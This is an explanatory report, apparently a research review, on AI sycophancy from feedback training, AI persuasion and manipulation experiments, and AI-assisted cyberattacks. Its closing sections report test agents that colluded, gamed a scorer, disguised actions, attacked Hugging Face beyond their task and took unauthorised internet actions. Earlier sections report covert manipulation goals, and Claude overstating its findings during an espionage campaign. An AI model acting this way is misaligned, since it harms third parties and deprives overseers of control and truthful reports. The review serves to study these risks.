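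Real users also rate very few replies, while the simulation labelled an eighth of all conversations as good or bad. A large number of users may make up for this. If 2% of users are vulnerable and everyone is equally likely to react, a company that trains on 100,000 positive reactions has 2,000 from vulnerable people. It is unclear whether that is enough for a model to learn to target them.

The researchers didn't test real users because repeated rounds of training would have been expensive, and deliberately exposing people to such a chatbot would have been hard to justify. They instead cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human ratings became better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. The study is evidence that models trained this way can deceive real people, though in lower-stakes tasks.

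### A chatbot trained on hearts

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how Meta trained a model to predict its own users' reactions. People can attach a heart to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot, but only about one reply in a thousand gets one. The team trained a reward model on a million replies, 100,000 of them with hearts, to predict which would earn a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated closely with the change in hearts (0.95), so Meta could estimate how people would react to a new version before releasing it.

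They then trained three versions of the chatbot, which differed only in how much the predicted hearts counted alongside helpfulness and safety. In a live A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

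The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, about 280 extra hearts per million replies. The significance test treated every prompt as independent, although one person may send dozens, so the 9.7% result is less certain than its p-value of 0.034 suggests.

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The most heavily trained version of the chatbot began to say goodbye for no reason, sometimes several times in a row. This exploited a weakness in the score, but it did users little harm and probably made them talk to the chatbot less.

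Other changes are harder to judge. The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a person may be lonely or upset and may value agreement most. The reward model also tended to give refusals lower scores, even when they were appropriate, because people rarely reward a chatbot for saying no. Meta used a separate safety score to counter this, but safety still fell somewhat in both versions trained on hearts. Han and colleagues didn't report whether any particular group of users fared worse.

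Companion apps may carry more risk. Williams and colleagues noticed that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This is suggestive at most, because few companies say how they train their models, and an app that offers friendship probably attracts more people who are already in distress.

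### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, that had the same problem in a more serious form. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The release began on 24 April and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began to restore the old version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

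One of the changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably added to the problem because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

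OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' reactions. An A/B test that measures approval can't detect that a model has become too good at winning it. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

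The episode is strong evidence that a deployed chatbot can please people in ways that are bad for them, but much weaker evidence of exploitation in the simulated study's sense. The flattery was obvious enough for OpenAI to withdraw the update within days, and OpenAI reported no sign that the model had singled out vulnerable users. It said that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

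### What feeds do to their readers

Experiments on social media feeds have involved far more people than experiments on chatbots. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes the best-known one. For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some posts from the feeds of 689,003 people. Some people saw fewer posts with positive words, others saw fewer with negative words, and control groups lost a similar number of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in people's own posts.

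People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand, and slightly more negative ones. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The largest effects were 0.02 standard deviations. The smallest was reported as 0.001, which looks like a misprint for 0.01, the value implied by the paper's test statistic. By the usual formula for comparing averages, detecting even the larger effect takes about 39,000 people per group, which explains why only a platform could run the experiment. Kramer and colleagues argue that tiny effects matter across hundreds of millions of users. That may be true, but using fewer positive words doesn't necessarily mean a person is sadder.

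In this experiment, the researchers chose what to hide, and no system learned from the results while it ran. It therefore doesn't prove that Facebook's algorithm manipulates emotions, though people often cite it as proof. It does show that a feed can influence people slightly without their noticing. The stronger objection is that Facebook relied on its general data policy instead of asking participants for consent. Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the study may not have fully followed the principles of informed consent, although the federal research rules didn't bind Facebook as a private company.

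Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested a real recommender system. In 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological. Among the roughly 1,200 who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm used X more, and their views on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Party allegiance, hostility towards the other party and wellbeing didn't measurably change.

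Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. This may also explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram found no change in political attitudes when it switched people to a chronological feed, since the algorithm might already have had its effect by then.

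The X experiment shows that a recommender can change people's opinions as well as hold their attention. The company also makes choices about ranking, so the experiment can't show that the system learned to change opinions because doing so earned clicks. The influence may come mostly from which posts people see, rather than their order. In *The Ranking Effect* (2025), a randomised experiment with 585 people and snapshots of Reddit's popular posts, a post's position within the top ten did not significantly affect how trustworthy or good people thought it was.

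Better evidence of a conflict between engagement and people's wishes comes from an audit of Twitter (now X) by Smitha Milli and colleagues, which compared each user's algorithmic and chronological feeds at the same moment. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), which reuses their data, reports that the algorithmic feed contained more emotional posts and more hostility towards the other side, and that users didn't necessarily prefer these posts. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) more strongly describes the amplified content as divisive posts that users say they don't want. Clicks and stated wishes can differ for innocent reasons, because people may be embarrassed to admit what they enjoy. But clicks also come disproportionately from people who react a lot. Young adults interviewed for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*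 (2026) suspected that this lets the most opinionated users dominate everyone's feed.

### The case for training on feedback

Most feedback probably makes these systems better for their users. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI points out, and the user often knows this better than anyone else. The usual alternative is to pay annotators to rate replies according to the company's guidelines, but Han and colleagues argue that annotators may have different priorities from ordinary users. At Meta, hearts generally correlated with helpfulness until training optimized heavily for hearts. People also gave hearts to factual answers they thought were correct, as well as to warm ones.

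Meta also found that people whose first-day reactions included a larger share of hearts were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. An increase of ten percentage points in that share went with 8% higher odds of staying. This is some evidence that hearts reflect lasting satisfaction, but it's only a correlation. People also return to things that are bad for them, such as gambling.

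Dropping user feedback wouldn't remove the problem, because models can learn to mislead paid annotators too. The model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate its reply, though, so it can learn tricks that work on annotators in general but can't tailor them to one person's weaknesses.

The simulated therapy experiment partly supports the case for feedback training. The 98% of users who rewarded good advice kept getting it, so the training served them even as it harmed the other 2%. To test whether a real chatbot does the same, a company could randomly assign people to versions with and without feedback training, then compare them months later on measures that don't depend on their ratings, such as debt or drinking. It would need to look at the worst-affected few per cent as well as the average. Neither Meta nor OpenAI reported such a comparison.

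## Does adapting to the individual make AI more persuasive or manipulative?

One chatbot trained on simulated users learned to encourage harmful habits only in the 2% of users who were vulnerable. This fits the common fear that AI gains its power over people by finding each person's weak points.

Studies of AI persuasion often mix up three processes. Tailoring means choosing what to say based on facts the system already has about someone, such as age, politics or personality. Adapting during a conversation means using the person's replies to choose the next message, which is closed-loop probing of one individual. Training on many people's responses happens before the system interacts with a new person, and may only teach the system what works on most people.

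### The best single message

An AI that persuades people better than a leaflet does may simply have better arguments. To show that it gained from individual probing, researchers have to compare it with the best single message for everyone:

G = E[Yᵢ(mᵢ)] − maxₘ E[Yᵢ(m)]

Here Yᵢ(m) is how far message m moves person i, mᵢ is the message the system picks for that person, and E is the average over people. The last term is the average effect of the single message that works best when sent to everyone. G is the gain from choosing individually.

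Suppose a message based on statistics moves half of people by 10 points and the other half by 4, while a personal story moves the first half by 4 and the second half by 10. Either message alone averages 7 points. A system that always picked the better message for each person would average 10, a gain of 3. If it picked correctly only 60% of the time, it would average 7.6, a gain of 0.6. A researcher who compared that same system with a weaker message that averages 3 points would report a gain of 4.6, most of which has nothing to do with adapting to the individual. If everyone responds best to the same message, adapting can't beat sending that message to everyone, however much the system knows about each person.

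### What made 19 models more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, came close to measuring this gain for tailoring. They had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Each person rated a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the model argued for an assigned side. The researchers varied the model, its training and its instructions separately:

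| What changed | Compared with | Extra change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Model size: ten times the computing power in training | The smaller model | 1.59 |
| Further training: imitating successful conversations | The same open models without it | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Further training: a reward model picks each reply | The same open models without it | 2.32 |
| The same reward-model method | Commercial models without it | 0.63 |
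| Prompting: use facts and evidence | "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Personalisation | The same methods without personal data | 0.43 |

The personalisation figure combines three methods. The researchers put people's initial opinions and reasons into the model's instructions, trained models on conversations labelled with people's traits, or gave the traits to the reward model. None of these methods added more than a point. The average effect is probably real (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), but the average conversation shifted people's opinions by 9.4 points, so personal data accounted for very little of that shift.

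If people's final ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, a study would need about 34,000 people per group to detect a difference of 0.43 points, based on the standard sample-size formula for comparing two averages.

Both the personalised and the ordinary models could read people's replies, though, so this result doesn't show whether adapting during a conversation makes AI more persuasive. A more relevant comparison found that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 52% more. But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average and had room for many more arguments, which could explain the difference. A better control would show people the AI's side of somebody else's conversation. If this were equally persuasive, responding to the individual would have added nothing.

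The reward model is also hard to classify, because it combines learning from many people with adapting to one. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion, given what they had said so far. At each turn, the AI wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. With this method, the open models made about 1.15 more factual claims per conversation. Across the study, each extra claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion, so extra claims would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The rest could come from replies that suited the listener, or from replies that would have worked better on anyone.

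The results for prompting give less support to individual probing. Two of the tested strategies depend heavily on the listener: moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences. Both worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive, and telling it to supply facts worked best.

Many of those facts were wrong. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, compared with 78% when given other instructions. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material. The errors don't seem to have persuaded people, because telling one model to invent information made it no more convincing.

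### Studies that found a bigger role for personal data

Other experiments found larger effects, including two described in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026). Sandra Matz and colleagues ran four studies with 1,788 people, in which ChatGPT's personalised messages about subjects such as exercise and charity were significantly more influential than its ordinary ones. Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person. GPT-4 with personal data about its opponent had 81.2% higher odds of winning them over than a human without such data. If the human had a 30% chance of success, the AI would have about a 44% chance.

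The 81.2% figure compares an AI that had personal data with humans who did not, so it combines two differences. Without personal data, GPT-4's advantage over humans was smaller and not statistically significant. This suggests that the data helped, but by much less than 81%. The type of personalisation also varies between studies. Writing a message to match a measured personality trait may work better than giving a model a list of facts and letting it decide how to use them.

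Dalmiere and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 835 people read texts on ten divisive issues. All the AI texts were personalised, but GPT-4's texts were no more persuasive than a neutral text. Personalisation evidently doesn't help much if the argument is weak. Training a small model on persuasive arguments improved its persuasiveness by 0.30 standard deviations, while further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added almost nothing (0.03).

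That is nearly the reverse of the 2025 result, where imitation helped little and a model of people's reactions helped a lot. But Dalmiere and colleagues started from a different kind of model, one they had first trained on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing requests to persuade, so there may have been more for imitating good arguments to improve. No participant saw an unpersonalised AI text, so we can't tell from the experiment what personalisation contributed.

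### Against debaters and canvassers

Professional persuaders have long practice in reading others. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with such experts in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The preprint appeared in June, and a revised version in November added a follow-up survey. The human persuaders included world-championship debaters, who prepared in advance and could win £1,000. The people being persuaded weren't told whether they were talking to an AI.

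In the first two experiments, AI moved opinions 13.9 points more than a neutral conversation did and 6.0 points more than the debaters did. Some debaters then got a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at key moments, but they still moved opinions 4.1 points less than the AI did. In the third experiment, AI moved opinions 5.9 points more than 19 professional canvassers did, although a typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations.

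The most obvious difference was speed. The AI's messages averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and pace, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, to about the same level as the coached debaters'. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation also fell, from 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, whether the persuader was human made no significant difference.

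This is good but not conclusive evidence that the advantage came from supplying more information faster. Slowing the AI down also left it less room to respond to what people said, so they felt less understood. That rating fell by 6.8 points, but their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell more, by 11.8 points. The link between claims and persuasion is also a correlation, because no one randomly varied the number of claims per conversation while keeping everything else the same.

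Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that the more claims an AI makes, the more likely a person is to hear the argument they find most convincing. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of being one that matters to a particular listener. Twelve claims then have a 46% chance of including at least one that does, and 37 claims have an 85% chance. An AI could hit someone's weak point this way without learning what it was, which would be open-loop probing, like a fuzzer that sends many inputs and ignores the replies.

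In the first three experiments, every AI had instructions to persuade with information, so the results can't show what an AI could do if it looked for a person's weak points instead. The human persuaders were free to look for them. In 71% of their conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, but the persuaders chose their own approach and may have used these methods with the people who were hardest to persuade.

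The fourth experiment measured donations and had 2,888 participants, including a control group. After talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI used a single strategy for everyone, explaining concretely what a donation achieves. It could still adapt its wording to each person, but it didn't need a separate strategy for each donor to succeed.

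Packing a conversation with facts may help less in changing people's actions than in changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), several of the same researchers had AI ask people to sign real petitions, and information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to act.

Most of the change in opinion also wore off. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, 2,782 people rated the same issues again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. It is unknown whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up. A system that adapts to individuals might gain more from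 repetition because it would have longer to learn.

### Hidden goals and psychological tactics

An AI that argues openly for a policy is easier to guard against than one that poses as a neutral adviser. In Sabour's trial, 233 people faced hypothetical financial or emotional decisions, each with one good option and three harmful ones. They rated the options before and after talking to an AI assistant. One assistant tried to help, another had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of goal plus manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

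| Assistant | Switched to a harmful option (financial) | Switched to a harmful option (emotional) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The abstract gives slightly different financial figures, 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden goal. With either set of figures, the hidden goal has a large effect on people's choices, and the added tactics have no visible further effect.

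The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect of the tactics. With about 39 people per assistant for each type of decision, and three scenarios per person, it could easily have missed a true difference of ten percentage points. People's ratings of the options also shifted more with the tactics in financial decisions, though less in emotional ones. The tactics may have made people more suspicious. In the financial scenarios, 28.9% of people who used the assistant with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those whose assistant had only the hidden goal.

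A much larger Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, investments and food supplements. In one version, the model had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, it had the same goal but was told not to deceive anyone. In a third, people read cards that favoured one side.

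In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Both versions generally influenced people more than the cards did, but the more manipulative version was not significantly more effective than the other on policy. It did strengthen more people's existing views about investments and change more people's minds about supplements than the other version did.

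Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to produce less change, while those in which the model maligned other people or cast doubt on the person's surroundings tended to produce more. A model may use fear mainly when someone is already resisting, so the weaker results don't show that fear is ineffective.

Neither study isolated the effect of individual probing, because all the assistants could respond to the individual user. Akbulut and colleagues leave highly personalised techniques aimed at vulnerable people to future research. The two studies do suggest that a company may be able to steer its users by giving an ordinary chatbot a hidden goal, without also giving it a list of psychological tactics.

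### Practising on simulated listeners

A system that is to learn how to adapt needs feedback after each message, over thousands of conversations. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, get this from a simulated listener. It is a surrogate for a person, and its "beliefs" can be read out in a way that no real person's can:

1. A language model plays a listener with a hidden profile. One listener might distrust any pressure, for example, and another might see the issue as part of their identity.
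2. The persuader, a smaller model that can't see the profile, sends a message, and the listener replies.
3. The program makes a copy of the conversation and puts three yes-or-no questions to the listener in the copy. They ask whether the persuader understands its worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether the listener is more open to the proposal than before.
4. The program reads how probable the listener model makes "yes" and "no", then deletes the copy, so the questions never affect the real conversation.
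5. Reinforcement learning rewards the persuader for any improvement in these answers, with a further reward that depends on how the conversation ends.

For each question, the score is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". If Bₜ is the average score after turn t, the reward for that turn is:

rₜ = (Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁) / 2

If a message raises the average from −0.3 to 0.1, it gets a reward of 0.2. A message that makes the listener more hostile gets a negative reward. Training on the final decision alone doesn't show which of several messages helped.

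In 120 test scenarios, the trained persuader won full agreement 52.5% of the time, compared with 35.8% for the same model trained only on outcomes and 25.8% for the best ordinary model. The training also helped with listener models not used in the persuader's training. The persuader has to infer from the replies why a listener is resisting, so probing individuals seems to work, at least on simulated listeners.

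As with the earlier surrogates, some of the gain may not carry over to people, because the listener follows rules that the researchers chose. For instance, the listener becomes permanently resistant to a strategy if the persuader repeats it more than twice without progress, but real people may not.

Researchers can check simulated listeners against real people. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had people report their belief after every message from an AI. Their analyses cover 255 conversations. Among the participants whose beliefs they sorted into patterns, about half barely changed their beliefs, while the rest shifted a lot early on and then moved partway back.

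Ordinary language models playing the listener didn't reproduce this well. When a separate model rated how human each listener seemed from 0 to 100, real people scored 80.0 and the ordinary simulated listeners scored 64.7. Moore and colleagues then built a listener that tracks several linked beliefs and adjusts them after each argument, and it scored 81.3. These ratings are weak evidence because they come from a language model. For training, it matters more that changing the simulated listener changed which AI persuaders did best, so a system could become very good at persuading a simulated listener that doesn't respond as real people do.

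Liu and colleagues' listener has more structure than an ordinary role-playing model, so these failures may not all apply to it. Testing the trained persuader on people, alongside the same model without the training, would show whether they do. In the earlier choice game, an adversary trained on a surrogate kept about three quarters of its effect against real players, but that game was far simpler than a conversation. The 2025 study avoided the problem by training its reward model on real people's changes of mind, and the reward model helped with new people, at least for the open models.

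### Phishing emails and a secret experiment on Reddit

Phishing trials come closer to measuring real harm than rating scales do. In 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues had an AI system search the web for information on each target and write them a personal email. Of the people who got one, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts. Only 12% clicked the link in ordinary phishing emails.

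The 42-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation, though it is often read that way, because the ordinary emails weren't the best single message anyone could have sent and may have been worse in every respect. The trial also had only 101 volunteers in four groups, so the true click rate for the AI emails could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 72%. In 2025 Reuters worked with Heiding to send chatbot-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. Those emails were aimed at older people in general, but the two trials differed in too many other ways to attribute the lower click rate to the lack of personal details. A fair test would send one strong email to half of a group and individually researched versions of it to the other half.

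The University of Zurich's undisclosed experiment on Reddit came closer to such a test. From November 2024 to March 2025, its researchers ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a forum where people post an opinion and give a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Some of the AI comments were based only on the post. For others, the researchers used a second model to guess the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. A third set came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas.

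According to the team's unpublished draft, 17% of the general comments earned deltas, compared with 18% of the personalised ones, 9% of those from the specially trained model and about 3% of those from human users. If these figures are right, AI was far more persuasive than the forum's ordinary users, and guessing at people's traits added almost nothing.

The figures need a lot of caution. The AI accounts invented identities, including a trauma counsellor and a survivor of sexual assault, so false personal authority may explain some of their success. Forum users who comment in passing are also a weaker comparison than debaters with £1,000 at stake. The researchers abandoned publication after an outcry over experimenting on people without their consent, and the draft never went through peer review. The experiment was also far too small to show what personalisation adds. Telling 17% from 18%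 reliably would take about 22,600 posts for each version, by the formula for comparing two response rates, and the researchers had a few hundred to divide among all three versions.

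## Has AI been seen probing real systems and people without permission?

The Zurich researchers used AI on people who hadn't agreed to take part, but only to study persuasion. Criminals and government hackers have used it to break into computer systems and steal from them. In two sets of tests in July 2026, AI agents also attacked real targets that nobody had told them to attack.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

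In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, some of which led to stolen data.

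People chose the targets and deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. Claude scanned each network, listed the services it found, looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits and used the target's responses to check whether the exploits worked. In one example, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours, while a human operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. People also approved the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take.

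Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself. It doesn't explain how it calculated this, but it reports bursts of several operations per second, which is far too fast for a person. The estimate also doesn't measure the quality of the work. Claude's output often overstated its results, listing passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. An attacker who misreads a target's response will choose the next step badly, so the operators had to check Claude's output.

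Several outside experts were sceptical. Dan Tentler, who founded the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get such good work out of models that so often frustrate everyone else. Kevin Beaumont, another security researcher, said the attackers hadn't invented anything new, and Anthropic agrees that they relied mostly on standard open-source tools. AI CERTs (2026) mentions researchers who urged caution because there was little independent validation. Their caution is reasonable, because Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces that other companies could look for in their own logs. Tentler's doubt is easier to answer, because the work wasn't especially good. Only a handful of the 30 attempts succeeded, and some findings were invented.

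### Later criminal and state cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and this time it does include technical traces. Four of the cases show what the attackers probed and how they used the responses:

| Attackers, according to Anthropic | What they probed | What guided the next step | Reported harm |
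|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, linked to Russian espionage | Email and remote-access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government bodies | Whether security products detected the group's malware; if so, agents rebuilt it | Stolen mailboxes from drone-part makers; over 300,000 identity records from a North African agency |
| GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group | Network and security products; about 50 organisations | Whether a trial exploit worked on a laboratory copy | Stolen student data and citizens' records |
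| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | 1.8 million Android apps, searched for exposed passwords and keys | Which credentials worked, and what they opened | Over a terabyte of data from one technology provider |
| GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies in four days | Which attack had already worked on an earlier victim | Stolen access keys from an AI vendor |

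GTG-20006 was probing the defenders' software as well as its victims. A security product either flags a piece of malware or doesn't, and an agent can use that clear feedback to keep altering the malware until nothing flags it. Anthropic says attackers can now, at least in theory, get past new detections faster than defenders can write them. It doesn't say how long this group's rebuilds took, so it's unclear whether the group was that fast.

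CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) attributes GTG-10007's search for exploits, which produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, to two Chinese undergraduates. Anthropic says only that two of the group's members were undergraduates, and that one of them had already interned at a security company. The case is therefore weaker evidence that AI lets beginners do expert work than CyberScoop's account suggests.

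On 16 November 2026, Google's security researchers described another automated operation. According to *Google* (2026), from the Romanian news site Realitatea, they found a server on which several AI agents compared software from before and after security updates. This helped the agents work out what each update had fixed, so that they could attack sites that hadn't installed it. The targets were French websites, mainly in media, entertainment and education, and the server held data stolen from victims. Realitatea calls this the first attack in which AI found and exploited vulnerabilities without a human operator. The server shows that the system could work without an operator, but not that every theft happened without human help. Russian comments in the files suggest who wrote them, but don't prove that the Russian state was involved.

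### Attacks on water, energy and transport

The best-documented case is the January 2026 attempt, mentioned earlier, on the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach* (2026), intruders who had already broken into the utility's business network told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server connecting that network to industrial equipment and identified it as an important target, although the intruders had shown no earlier interest in industrial systems. It then read the manufacturer's documentation, drew up a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the intruders reached the industrial network.

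The evidence here comes from outside Anthropic. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered the intruders' files, and Dragos, an industrial security company, analysed more than 350 of them. The files include a 17,000-line attack program that Claude wrote and kept revising as parts failed. Dragos believes that using Claude cut days or weeks of work to hours, but nobody timed the same job without AI. Dragos also said it hadn't yet seen AI attack industrial systems autonomously, and that current models gave attackers no new techniques for attacking them.

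The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates also broke into an airline and an energy company. At the airline, they reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. At the energy company, they claimed they could control the current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes, but Anthropic describes no case in which they did so.

Switzerland confirmed its first attacks by AI agents in November 2026. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that four of the five attacks succeeded. Three targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded without causing major disruption. Swiss officials say such agents switch methods when defences respond, which is closed-loop probing. They haven't named the victims, which may not have been power or water suppliers, since Swiss critical infrastructure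 also includes telecommunications. Two days before these figures came out, the Swiss cybersecurity agency NCSC had reported in *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* (2026) that every attack it knew of had succeeded, and it hasn't explained the change.

The attacks that did the most physical damage have the weakest known link to AI. ynet's *לא רק טילים וכטב"מים* reports that an October attack attributed to Iran's Revolutionary Guards hit more than 700 French businesses, where it shut down refrigeration, spoiled food and started fires. Investigators also suspect Iranian hackers of attacking water-treatment systems in the United States during the summer, and US authorities are looking into possible attacks on up to 50 commercial ships. Researchers found possible links between the hackers' tools and servers running Claude, but no proof that Claude was involved in an attack. The security firm Claroty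 used AI to reproduce six months of research on industrial refrigeration in 28 minutes, which makes it plausible that AI helped the attackers but isn't evidence that it did.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In the cases described so far, a person wanted the break-in, but AI agents have also attacked a company without being asked to. In July 2026, OpenAI tested agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that each require an agent to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

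METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored, rather than steal the answers. Within hours of making contact, they worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check the record of each run and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

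The agents couldn't see how the scorer worked, so they probed it. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, so that the others could learn from the results. They also looked for records of other ExploitGym runs at Hugging Face, because these might reveal more about the scoring. On 11 July an agent got Hugging Face's servers to return data they should have withheld. After a second agent repeated this and posted the result, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined in. By that afternoon, one of them could run its own code on the company's servers.

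More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it. Many recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but went ahead because it might help the group. They found little about the scorer. Activity fell on 12 July, when many runs ended, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access the next day. METR didn't assess how much damage they had done, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded that question.

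Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs. They had much better access than outsiders had to GTG-1002, but OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and had the right to remove confidential details. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which METR calls often unreliable. The transcripts weren't entirely reliable either, because about 7% contained actions that an agent had disguised. The disguised actions METR found were all small tests, but it couldn't rule out having missed some that were better disguised.

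METR also didn't investigate how training had produced this behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, including of the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

### Fake identities on GitHub

AISI had a similar problem two weeks later. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve two simulated attack ranges. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

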